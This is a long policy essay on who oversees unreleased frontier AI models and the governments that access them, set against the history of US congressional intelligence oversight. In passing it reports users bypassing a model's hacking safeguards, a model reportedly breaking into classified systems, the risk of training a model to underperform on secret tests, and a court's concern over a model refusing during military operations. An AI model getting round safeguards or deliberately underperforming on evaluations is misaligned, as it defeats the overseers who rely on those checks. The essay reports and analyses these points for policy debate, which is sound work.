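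Even under the FRONTIER Act, courts generally could not review an order until it became final, so a mistaken provisional order might last 45 days without review. That is slightly longer than the 42 days during which only Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview. The bill would also forbid officials, including the president, to use any other route to restrict models on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, though a determined administration could perhaps give a different reason.

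The narrow definitions that guard against abuse also fail to cover cases A and B, and widening them enough to do so would be dangerous. An official who could suspend a model because its owner was using it to influence legislation would have power over lobbying, which is often legitimate and sometimes directed at the official's own government. It would be safer to let an independent body demand answers about such uses, publish what the public needs to know and refer suspected crimes to prosecutors. Voters could then judge the campaign in case B for themselves, provided they heard about it before the vote.

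## Who restrains a government that can see and use these models?

An official who can see an unreleased model learns much of what its developer's insiders know, and if she can also run it, she can do most of what they could. Officials could exploit a model in all three cases just as well as insiders could. In case A, a Treasury employee who reads that a launch will be months late could bet against the developer's shares. In case B, a White House aide could have the model plan the president's next campaign. In case C, an intelligence agency could use it to read an opposition senator's email. Governments also have police and armies, which no developer has.

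Officials could also favour some companies over others by passing on a developer's research secrets or delaying its model until a friendlier rival catches up. Or they could collude with a developer's leaders, who would give the administration early use of the model in return for lax oversight. More visibility wouldn't help here, because the officials would already know about the exploitation and benefit from it.

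Some of these dangers depend on whether officials can inspect a model or use it. Inspecting it means testing what it can do, or reading records of what the company's staff have done with it, to reach a finding about the model or the company. Officials who can use the model can give it their own work and get back intelligence, a plan or a way into somebody's computer. A check on private power requires only access to inspect, but in 2026 the US government sought both.

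### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The first conflict of the year was over how the government could use the models. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, was already a customer for Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's terms forbade using them for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the following chronology, taken from a later court opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March, and on 6 March the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

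The government had normally reserved this label for companies tied to foreign adversaries. It stops defence contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the department. In a CNBC interview relayed by Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, argues that weapons makers must be able to use a military supplier's products.

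The department has a good democratic argument. Voters can remove a president who misuses the army but have no such power over Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, so it seems wrong for him to decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Amodei replied that he accepted the military's authority over operations and wanted exceptions for only two broad areas of use, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. He also said that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons.

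CNBC reported that the department still used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed. In April, Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, was using Mythos, the model Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release.

This showed other developers what might happen if they refused the government something, though the aim was not to find out what Anthropic did with its unreleased models. A few months later, the government began asking those developers for early access.

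### Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after Executive Order 14409 set up voluntary testing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it could not give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Fable 5 is a version of Mythos 5 with reduced abilities in hacking, biology and some other areas. Lutnick's order also covered foreigners on Anthropic's staff, according to a reportedly leaked copy that the America First Policy Institute describes. Anthropic could not easily separate foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

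Officials acted after learning that users could bypass the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) says that Amazon alerted the White House to the problem. Officials also feared that military intelligence services in China or Russia might use the models. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access for selected partners, including their foreign employees, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on Fable 5. It cited Anthropic's progress on safeguards.

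The controls surprised allied governments, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. Defense One (2026) reported that the order could disrupt the NSA's work with Mythos.

The America First Policy Institute sees the controls as proof that the administration takes security seriously. The Stimson Center, a foreign policy think tank, points out that a government can use export controls and model reviews to discipline a company it dislikes as well as to protect people, and that Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. The Center for American Progress, which distrusts the administration, concedes that this particular action may have been legitimate. The controls had a specific technical cause and ended within three weeks, which fits the official account. But the government published no standard for deciding when a weakness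 in a model's safeguards justifies such an order, so nobody can check whether it would have treated another company the same way.

A company that lost access sued the government over what export-control law covers, according to the news site SAN. In the 1990s, a federal judge ruled that a student's encryption code was speech protected by the First Amendment. Some lawyers doubt that the ruling in that case, brought by Daniel Bernstein, would extend to model weights, and no court has decided the question.

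### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI and Altman both said publicly that the government had asked for this, and Altman called it "bad news". SAN cites a Guardian report that the government was "approving access customer by customer" and that Lutnick had pressed Altman to get other agencies' agreement before even the limited release. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

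The White House calls this cooperation voluntary. The executive order requires no licence, so the company still has the legal right to decide whether to release a model. Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, says the result is still "de facto licensing". OpenAI agreed to the government's request two weeks after Anthropic lost its two best models. Conner thinks the export controls are now an implicit threat to every developer.

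Conner's description seems right for GPT-5.6, since a company doesn't usually need approval to sell its own product. It's harder to say how common the practice is. A developer that refused a request and suffered no penalty would be evidence against his description, but outsiders can't look for one because the government has not said which companies take part.

On 3 August the White House announced that it had completed the voluntary framework, but wouldn't disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the large developers who discussed it with officials the next day agreed to the arrangement. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports fears that companies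 the White House hadn't briefed would stay out because they didn't know what they would be joining. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) adds that the preview largely excluded open-source developers and that groups from both left and right want the framework published.

In October, two Democratic senators asked the administration how much the industry had influenced the framework (Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026). That same month, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covers and who has access to it.

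Some of the secrecy has a reason. A developer that knew the questions in the classified hacking test could train a model to do badly on them. That risk doesn't explain why the administration can't publish the rules on who gets early access.

Conner describes a hypothetical in which the administration, under unpublished rules, decides that the Republican National Committee is a "trusted partner" that may use the latest models before an election and that the Democratic National Committee is not, and nobody else knows. No evidence suggests that this happened. The advantage might be modest, because public models can already produce persuasive facts quickly. But a campaign could also use a stronger model for strategy or research on opponents, and a few weeks' lead would matter most just before a vote. Publishing the list of partners would remove most of this danger, though it would also show thieves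 where to look for the models.

The Stimson Center objects more broadly that restricted releases and export controls concentrate control of AI in a few companies and agencies while doing little to fix the weak software that makes AI hacking dangerous. It wants the government to put more effort into repairing software and to support open models, which it says trail the best closed ones by only six to nine months. Better-defended computers would help against case C, whether the attacker worked for a company or an agency, but not against cases A and B. Open models would not end the advantage of people who can use a model before its release.

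### The NSA and access to every model

On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference that "we want access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that the agency was in extensive discussions with leading developers. The NSA needs some access to do its part in the government's classified tests, but it is also a spy agency that wants better tools. Bennet (2026), in *NSA Deputy Director Tim Kosiba Details Agency’s Push for Access*, describes the strategy as a way for the NSA to acquire AI faster.

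Government inspection and use of these models already overlap. Small Wars Journal's *NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops* (2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report that about six Anthropic engineers were working at the NSA to help it apply Mythos to intelligence work. The newspaper could not establish whether the NSA used the model for attacks. British intelligence agencies have said they have access to Mythos through the AI Security Institute, which also tests models for danger.

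Even a careful agency would find it hard to separate testing a model's hacking ability from using it. Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a model can break into well-defended networks and tries it on the government's own. Senator Mark Warner says the NSA's director told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, although no agency has publicly confirmed this. A successful test produces a list of real flaws, many of them in software that other governments, companies and politicians also use. The agency then has to decide whether to have the flaws repaired or keep them for spying.

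The NSA has faced this choice before. It reportedly kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows to itself for more than five years, until its tool for exploiting the flaw leaked. In 2017 attackers used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England.

Limiting inspectors' computing power would not solve the problem. In the worked example of compute accounts, case C needed ten chips, so an agency with 100 chips for testing could run ten such attacks at once. More useful rules would confine tests to sealed networks, separate testers from spies, and require a record of every session, which somebody outside the agency could read. These rules would work better for trading and persuasion than for attacks, because a tester can check forecasts against last year's prices, or try arguments on paid volunteers, without producing anything an official could use against a real opponent.

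The America First Policy Institute argues that the government needs to use the models, because "awareness may not be enough". If foreign spies stole an undisclosed model, they would have better hacking tools than the agencies defending American networks. The institute therefore wants the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies to have the strongest models early enough to find and fix flaws first. This is a strong argument for giving defenders the models, but not for putting those defenders in a spy agency. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian networks, would be a less worrying choice, although the Stimson Center notes that the administration has proposed cutting its budget by $700 million for 2027.

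### Anthropic's two lawsuits

Anthropic sued over its supply chain designations in two courts because the Defense Department had relied on two laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the designations. She found that the department had violated the First Amendment by acting on "a desire to make a public example" of the company. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that a permanent injunction now blocks that designation.

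On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It held that a supplier can be a security risk under a 2018 procurement law without intending harm. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court pointed to an agency where Claude had declined to answer questions from researchers, and to Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would break its terms. The court found it reasonable for the department to fear that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. The majority also excused the department for skipping steps the law requires before a designation, because it thought they would not have changed the result. Judge Henderson dissented because she thought the law required malicious intent.

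National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government may now be able to use this law against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with what it wants to do. Anthropic made a similar argument in its 13 October petition for the full court to rehear the case. It claimed that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

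Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that on 18 November the administration opposed Anthropic's request for a rehearing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by early December. Michael said on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk.

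The courts have restrained the government to some extent. A judge ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its opinions, and she ordered the government to stop. But her final ruling came almost six months after the designation, and the appeals court deferred to the department because it had claimed a threat to national security. The courts were also able to rule only because Anthropic was willing to sue. A developer whose leaders had a private bargain with the administration would have no reason to do so.

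### Checks on the government's own use of AI

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that the existing checks on how governments use AI are weak and that AI could weaken them further. Developers can't do much, because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data. So although usage records could expose an executive's private project, the company might have none when the user is an agency. Legislatures often lack access to classified work and the expertise to judge it.

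Officials and soldiers who refuse orders may be the most important check. Forethought cites South Korea in 2024, where several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. A government that replaced such people with AI would lose that protection, just as an AI developer that automated its work would lose the engineers who might object. The government would also lose the slowness of a large bureaucracy, which makes it hard for a leader to pursue thousands of opponents at once. Forethought accepts that companies have the same problem but considers governments a special danger because of their size and monopoly on legitimate violence.

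It proposes several measures for the United States. Agencies would have to log their use of AI comprehensively and keep the logs as federal records. Software would flag suspicious behaviour to an outside body, ideally a congressional committee or a court like the one that approves foreign intelligence surveillance. Whistleblowers in national security agencies would find it easier to talk to Congress. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would get more capacity to examine classified uses of AI.

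The automatic flags would help most if Congress or a court chose what the software looked for. An agency that set its own criteria could leave out its director's conduct, much as a chief executive could exempt himself from his company's monitoring. Whistleblower reform would not have this weakness, but it would help less as AI systems took over the work and fewer people saw it.

Forethought also wants more work on AI systems that follow the law instead of simply obeying orders, but admits that nobody has settled which laws they should follow or how they should judge doubtful cases. A model that refused an illegal order could partly replace the officer who would have refused it. But the Defense Department's case against Anthropic rested partly on the fear that Claude might refuse during an operation. An administration that sees refusal as a supply chain risk probably wouldn't buy such a system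 unless Congress required it.

Congress could restrain such a government through the annual defence and intelligence bills, which it has to pass anyway. Forethought expects Congress to be more interested in oversight once the president's opponents control it, as they will from January. Forethought also concedes that new rules could slow the government's adoption of AI, which would be a serious problem if a hostile country were adopting it faster.

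### Does every watcher need a watcher?

If a developer's insiders need an overseer because nobody should have so much unseen power, then an overseer with the same power needs one too, and so on without end. Some people therefore conclude that oversight only moves the problem to someone else.

But this is only a serious objection if each watcher is about as dangerous as the people it watches. Suppose that each new watcher completely removes the danger below it but brings a danger of its own that is r times as large. If unwatched insiders pose a danger D, the danger left after n watchers is

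D × rⁿ

If D is 100 and r is 0.2, one watcher leaves a danger of 20, two leave 4 and three leave 0.8. The series still has no end, but after a few steps there is little left to worry about. If r is 1.5, one watcher makes the danger 150, two make it 225, and it would have been better to leave the insiders alone. (The numbers are invented, and real watchers would not completely remove the danger below them.)

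The value of r depends mostly on what the watcher can do. A civilian inspector who can read a developer's records but not run its models could leak secrets or trade on them, but the developer's leaders could do much more harm. An agency that can run every company's best model, block its rivals' releases and call on the police could easily be more dangerous than any of the companies.

The traditional reply to the objection is that overseers can check each other, so none of them has to go unchecked. A court can overrule an agency, Congress can cut its budget, a company can sue it and a newspaper can expose it, and others can check each of these in turn. Anthropic's lawsuits show how this can work. The government was supposed to oversee the company, but the company sued and won one of the two cases.

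Mutual checks can work without a final watcher, but only if the watchers can find things out for themselves, act without the others' permission and gain something by speaking up. Secrecy prevents the first of these. Congress and the public can't object to a misuse of the framework if they don't know what the framework allows.

An agency is a weak check on the White House when its head also helps run the administration's AI policy. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The Force coordinates the administration's AI policy. Ferguson may well pursue the companies vigorously, but he is unlikely to expose a bargain between one of them and the White House.

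### Fear of a coup as a reason to install allies

The argument for visibility could also make matters worse if leaders believe it. A president who thinks a chief executive might use an unreleased model to seize power has a reason to put people he trusts in charge of watching the company. His opponents would see his allies gaining control of the most powerful technology in the country and might want their own people there instead. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a president is guarding against a coup or preparing to abuse the models himself, and a president who starts out guarding against a coup might later decide to abuse them.

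The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) describes changes at CAISI, the government's civilian testing body, that critics see as a step in this direction. The centre's director lost his job within days of his appointment in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has had no permanent leader since and has stopped publishing its findings. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Michael, who leads the Pentagon's side of the dispute with Anthropic, also sits on the Super Intelligence Force.

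Some defend the change by saying that a body with about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, could get more money and attention closer to the president. Critics worry that the White House could now alter findings and that nobody outside would know, because the findings are no longer public. The Associated Press did not report that anyone had altered a finding.

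This objection is about who chooses the supervisors, so it doesn't rule out supervision. A law could give them fixed terms, let both parties help choose them, and bar the president from firing them for what they find, although the Supreme Court has recently taken a broad view of the president's power to fire officials.

Relying on allies is also risky for the leader. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both supported dictators as protection against the other side, and some of those dictators later turned on their sponsors. An appointee who controlled the strongest models might not need the president for long. Whatever power Trump's appointees gain over the developers will pass to whoever wins the 2028 election.

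## How well have legislatures overseen secret intelligence work?

The US Congress has overseen spy agencies through permanent committees for fifty years, and its record is the closest precedent for official oversight of unreleased AI models. Newspapers revealed two of the agencies' most controversial programmes of this century before officials told most committee members about them, even though members can see classified material, are legally entitled to know what the agencies do, and help set the agencies' budgets.

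### From the Church Committee to the present system

For much of the Cold War, a few members of the armed services committees nominally supervised the CIA but mostly left it alone. Walter Pforzheimer, an early CIA legal counsel, recalled in 1988 that the agency hadn't been trying to hide anything, and that its main problem was getting Congress "to sit still and listen" (quoted in Homeland Security News Wire, *Congress Has a Chequered History of Overseeing U.S. Intelligence and National Security*).

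In December 1974, *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on Vietnam War opponents inside the United States. The Senate voted on 27 January 1975 to investigate, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*. Senator Frank Church, a Democrat, led the inquiry with a Republican vice chairman, John Tower.

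The Church Committee found that the CIA had opened and photographed more than 200,000 letters over twenty years. Telegraph companies had given the NSA copies of private telegrams for about thirty years. The FBI had tried to destroy Martin Luther King's reputation, and the CIA had plotted to kill Fidel Castro.

The Church Committee's final report came out on 29 April 1976, in six volumes and 2,702 pages. President Ford had wanted the committee to release only a summary, according to the Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee* (2021). The committee thought the country needed secret operations, with proper safeguards, according to the CIA's account, *A Look Back … The Church Committee Meets*. But it concluded that Congress had to watch the agencies continuously, according to the Senate history *Church Committee Created*. The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in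 1976, and the House followed in 1977. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which required a secret court's approval for most wiretapping of foreign spies and terrorists inside the United States.

Congress tightened the system after another scandal. In 1985 and 1986, officials in the Reagan administration secretly sold weapons to Iran and gave some of the profits to rebels in Nicaragua, although Congress had cut off military aid to them. President Reagan signed one approval after a shipment had taken place, and in another he told the CIA not to inform Congress. Members learned of the sales after a Lebanese magazine reported them. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* explains that Congress responded in 1989 by giving the CIA an independent inspector general, whom the Senate must confirm. Congress also set stricter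 rules on covert action in 1991.

### What the agencies must tell Congress

Under the U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions*, the president must keep both intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant planned ones, and promptly report any illegal ones. This gives the committees a chance to object, but the law doesn't require their approval.

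The U.S. Code section *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* sets separate rules for covert action, which it defines as activity intended to influence conditions abroad while hiding the American role. The president must first sign a "finding" that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. If there is no time to write the finding beforehand, he must do so within 48 hours of the decision. A finding can't approve past action or authorise a breach of the Constitution or any statute, and it must state whether outsiders will help pay for the action. The law also bans covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion or media.

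Normally the president must report the finding to both committees before the action begins. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", he may report it only to the "Gang of Eight", made up of the two party leaders in each chamber and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. He must give them his reasons in writing and give the other committee members a general description of the finding. After 180 days he must either let every member see the finding or give his reasons again, and nothing limits how often he can do this. He can also delay telling even the eight, as long as he later informs the committees "in a timely fashion" and explains the delay.

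U.S. law is ambiguous about when officials can withhold information. Under one provision, nothing in the chapter allows them to withhold information from the congressional intelligence committees on the grounds that sharing it would be an unauthorised disclosure. But the U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions* qualifies the duty to report with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods. Officials can rely on that phrase to withhold information.

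How officials classify an operation also affects who hears about it. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* explains that committee jurisdiction depends on how the government defines an activity and which law authorises it. Secret military operations may fall under a different part of the law from CIA covert action.

Congress has more direct control through funding. Agencies generally need specific authorisation to spend money on an intelligence activity, and they can't spend it on one Congress has refused to fund. Under a change made in December 2024, they also can't spend money on a new "controlled access program", which covers especially secret work, until they have notified the committees and congressional leaders.

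### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for Congress to watch an agency. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress goes looking for problems, for example by reading documents, commissioning studies, making field observations and holding hearings (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes). In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress gives citizens and interest groups the means to watch an agency and complain when something goes wrong.

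McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly prefers "fire alarms", where it responds to complaints from citizens and interest groups, to "police patrols", where it looks for problems itself. Patrols take a lot of resources and examine only a small sample of what an agency does, while complaints point Congress to problems that voters care about. A Congress that seems to neglect oversight may therefore be relying on alarms instead.

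Relying on complaints works well for farm subsidies, because a farmer who doesn't get his payment will complain, but badly for spying, because people whose calls the NSA has recorded usually don't know it. That leaves insiders to raise the alarm, and they may lose their jobs or go to prison for it. Lawmakers also have to judge whether an informant is right. In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) returned to patrols and alarms to ask how legislators can control officials who know more than they do.

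A whistleblower complaint did prompt congressional action in 2019, when an intelligence official told the intelligence community's inspector general that President Trump had pressed Ukraine to investigate Joe Biden. The acting Director of National Intelligence at first withheld the complaint from Congress, but the inspector general told the House Intelligence Committee that it existed, and the administration released it within weeks. The House impeached Trump that December, the Senate acquitted him, and he fired the inspector general in April 2020.

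### Why patrols are weak

If outsiders can't raise alarms, the committees have to look for problems themselves. In *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, Zegart argues that they do this badly and that Congress is largely to blame. Writing about ten years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, she drew on interviews with more than eighty officials, legislators and congressional staff.

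One problem is that few legislators have expertise in intelligence. Only two of the 535 members of the Congress elected in 2008 had worked for an intelligence agency, whereas a third or more of the members of the armed services committees typically had military experience. Several former CIA officers have since won seats. Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, said that learning the basics usually took half of a member's eight-year term on the committee. The Senate has since removed its limit on committee service, but the House still had one when Zegart wrote.

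Members also gain little politically by learning about intelligence. A senator from Iowa has to understand farming because his voters do, but no state has a similar concentration of people who care about intelligence. Members also can't tell voters what they have done on the committee. The share of the Senate intelligence committee's members who also held top leadership posts in the chamber fell from 73% in 1987 to 33% in 2007.

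The congressional intelligence committees did less visible work than other committees. In 2005 the House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings, while the Foreign Affairs Committee held 104. One staff member estimated that fewer than half of the members came in to read the classified material. The Government Accountability Office had been unable to audit the CIA for more than forty years.

Control of the budget was weaker than it looked, because the intelligence committees authorise spending while the appropriations committees provide the money. When Zegart wrote, the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee had seven professional staff for a $636 billion budget, or one for about every $91 billion. Kit Bond, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the subcommittee usually went through the entire intelligence bill in about twenty minutes.

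Agencies could exploit the division between the intelligence committees and the appropriators. In 2004 Senator John D. Rockefeller IV complained publicly that appropriators had overruled his committee's two bipartisan votes to cancel a secret satellite. *The New York Times* reported that its cost had risen from $5 billion to $9.5 billion and that it could take photographs only in daylight and clear weather.

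Zegart doubts that complete openness from the agencies would solve this. Even if they briefed Congress immediately and fully on everything, members would still need to know what to ask and be able to threaten an agency's budget.

### Senator Rockefeller's letter, 2003

Rockefeller had already faced a harder version of this problem. On 4 October 2001 President Bush authorised the NSA to intercept certain international calls and emails inside the United States without a FISA warrant, and to collect records of phone calls and emails in bulk. Three weeks later, officials told four members of Congress, the top two on each intelligence committee.

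Adler, Ekberg and colleagues (2014) describe what followed in detail in *Review of Senator John D. Rockefeller’s Service on the Senate Select Committee*. Their account draws partly on the memories of Rockefeller and his staff, so it presents his side. They report that the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, told a joint inquiry in October 2002 that Congress should ask voters where to draw the line between security and liberty. At the time, only two members of each committee knew that the warrantless programme had been running for a year.

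Rockefeller became vice chairman in January 2003 and attended briefings that month and on 17 July. After the second, he wrote to Vice President Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, could not consult staff or counsel, and felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". He wrote the letter by hand, reportedly because officials told him he had to write it himself.

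Cheney never replied. The committee's leaders heard nothing more about the programme until an emergency briefing on 10 March 2004, held after lawyers at the Justice Department refused to certify that part of it was legal. Officials there were preparing to resign. On 19 March Bush withdrew the NSA's authority to collect internet records in bulk, and the department later got the FISA court to approve a replacement. The lawyers, whose signatures the White House wanted, got the programme changed within weeks, after a senator's objection had failed to do so for eight months.

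*The New York Times* revealed the surveillance on 15 December 2005, and Rockefeller released his letter four days later. According to The Washington Times (2005), the committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, said he was "puzzled" and disputed that Rockefeller had been deeply concerned at the time. In his statement, reprinted in The American Spectator's *Roberts Rakes Rockefeller*, Roberts also denied that Rockefeller had been powerless. Rockefeller could have written again or threatened to hold up legislation, but he could not have explained to other senators why.

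The administration may also have lacked the authority to brief so few people. The rule about eight leaders applies to covert action, which the law defines to exclude activities whose main purpose is to gather intelligence. The surveillance programme therefore seems to fall under the ordinary duty to inform the whole committee. The Congressional Research Service reached a similar conclusion in January 2006, though the administration could point to the law's exception for sensitive sources and methods.

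All members of the Senate committee got access to information about the programme in May 2006, five months after newspapers revealed it. Three staff members also got access, but the Democrats' lawyer did not. In September, Rockefeller was still asking for the presidential orders and legal opinions, having received only a fax of approved talking points.

### The CIA's interrogation programme

The CIA began using harsh interrogation methods, including waterboarding, in August 2002. It told the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee a month later. The other members didn't get a briefing until 6 September 2006, the day President Bush publicly acknowledged the programme. *The Washington Post* had reported the CIA's secret prisons ten months earlier.

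In December 2007 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. Hayden, by then the CIA's director, offered the committee written records in their place. The interrogations described in these records were much worse than the agency had said, and in March 2009 the committee voted 14–1 for a full investigation. Its staff eventually had access to more than six million pages.

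The CIA insisted that the Senate Intelligence Committee's staff read the documents on computers it provided at a building in Virginia, but agreed to give them their own part of the network. There the staff found a draft internal CIA review that, according to the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, supported some of their criticisms and contradicted the agency's official response. The CIA suspected the staff should not have had the review and, in January 2014, told Feinstein it had searched their computers. She told the Senate in March that the search might have violated the constitutional separation of powers.

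John Brennan, then the CIA's director, denied that the agency had hacked the Senate. In July the agency's inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the committee's part of the network, and Brennan apologised. A review board later recommended no punishment. The CIA had also reported the committee's staff to the Justice Department for a possible crime. Feinstein said that the CIA lawyer who reported them was named more than 1,600 times in the study. The department prosecuted no one on either side.

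The committee published a summary of about 500 pages on 9 December 2014. The full report, which is more than 6,700 pages, remains classified. In the summary, the committee concluded that the harsh methods were not an effective way to get intelligence, that the CIA repeatedly gave inaccurate information to Congress and the White House, and that, under its own rules, the agency should not have held at least 26 of its 119 known prisoners.

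Former CIA directors rejected much of this. They argued that the interrogations had produced valuable intelligence and criticised the committee for not interviewing the people involved. The committee replied that a criminal investigation had prevented interviews and that it had used transcripts of earlier interviews.

President Obama had ended the programme in January 2009, before the investigation began, so the committee did not stop it. But the committee's work helped persuade Congress to restrict interrogation methods by law in 2015, which makes it harder for a later president to revive the programme's methods.

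### The Director of National Intelligence's answer, 2013

In the third case, the committee already knew that the NSA was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls under secret court orders. At a public hearing on 12 March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the agency collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir" and then "Not wittingly".

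Wyden knew the answer was false, and any other committee member who had read its classified material could have known too. His office had sent Clapper the question the day before and gave him a chance to correct the answer afterwards, but he did not correct it publicly. On 5 June, twelve weeks after the hearing, *The Guardian* published one of the court orders, which it had received from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. Clapper first said that he had given the "least untruthful" answer he could in public, and later that he had forgotten about the phone records. He apologised to the committee, and prosecutors never charged him.

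Wyden and a colleague had warned in 2011 that Americans would be angry if they learned how the government secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, the surveillance law passed after the 2001 attacks, but they could not explain what they meant. Congress renewed the relevant provision that year. The administration had provided a paper on bulk collection for members to read before the vote, but the House Intelligence Committee did not share it with the rest of the House.

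In a 2016 Brookings study of years of debates on the Patriot Act, Bendix and Quirk conclude that the executive branch was only partly to blame for unrestrained domestic spying, because Congress had also failed to control it. Most members of the intelligence committees knew about bulk collection and supported it, so better access would not have changed their minds.

Publicity led to the end of the government's bulk collection of phone records. In January 2014 an independent federal privacy board reported that it had found no case involving a terrorist threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to an investigation. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the Patriot Act had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended it a month later.

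### The British committee

Britain gives its legislature less power. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, created in 1994 and given stronger powers in 2013, has nine members from both houses. The prime minister nominates them and Parliament appoints them. Ministers can refuse to disclose information to the committee, and the prime minister can remove sensitive material from its reports. The committee usually examines operations only after they have ended.

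The committee can still produce strong evidence. In 2018, after reviewing about 40,000 documents, it reported 232 cases in which British personnel had supplied questions or intelligence to allies they knew or suspected were mistreating prisoners. But the committee ended its inquiry early because the government would not let it question some of the officers involved.

Another weakness is that the prime minister can delay the committee's reports. The committee sent its report on Russian interference to Boris Johnson in October 2019. He did not clear it for publication until after the general election that December, and it appeared only in July 2020. An American president can also delay a report by arguing over what to declassify, but has no role in choosing the members who write it.

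### What successful oversight has needed

The table compares the position of the Senate committee in the three American cases.

| | Surveillance, 2003 | Interrogation, 2009–2014 | Phone records, before June 2013 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff could work on it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Source of information | Briefings | Internal CIA documents | Briefings, court orders and reports |
| Support across parties for investigating | No investigation | At first | Little |
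| How the public found out | Newspaper report | Newspaper reports, then the committee's summary | Leak |

Staff access seems close to essential, because members sit on several committees and have little time to read six million pages. Staff need the right skills as well as clearances. In 2006 the Senate committee's Democrats could send staff to examine the surveillance programme but could not send their own lawyer, although the main dispute was about the law.

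Overseers need documents because a briefing contains what the agency has decided to reveal. The CIA had briefed the committee on interrogation for years before committee staff compared the agency's claims with its internal messages. The committee could not have discovered the inaccuracies by asking for another briefing, though the former directors have a point that documents alone can mislead.

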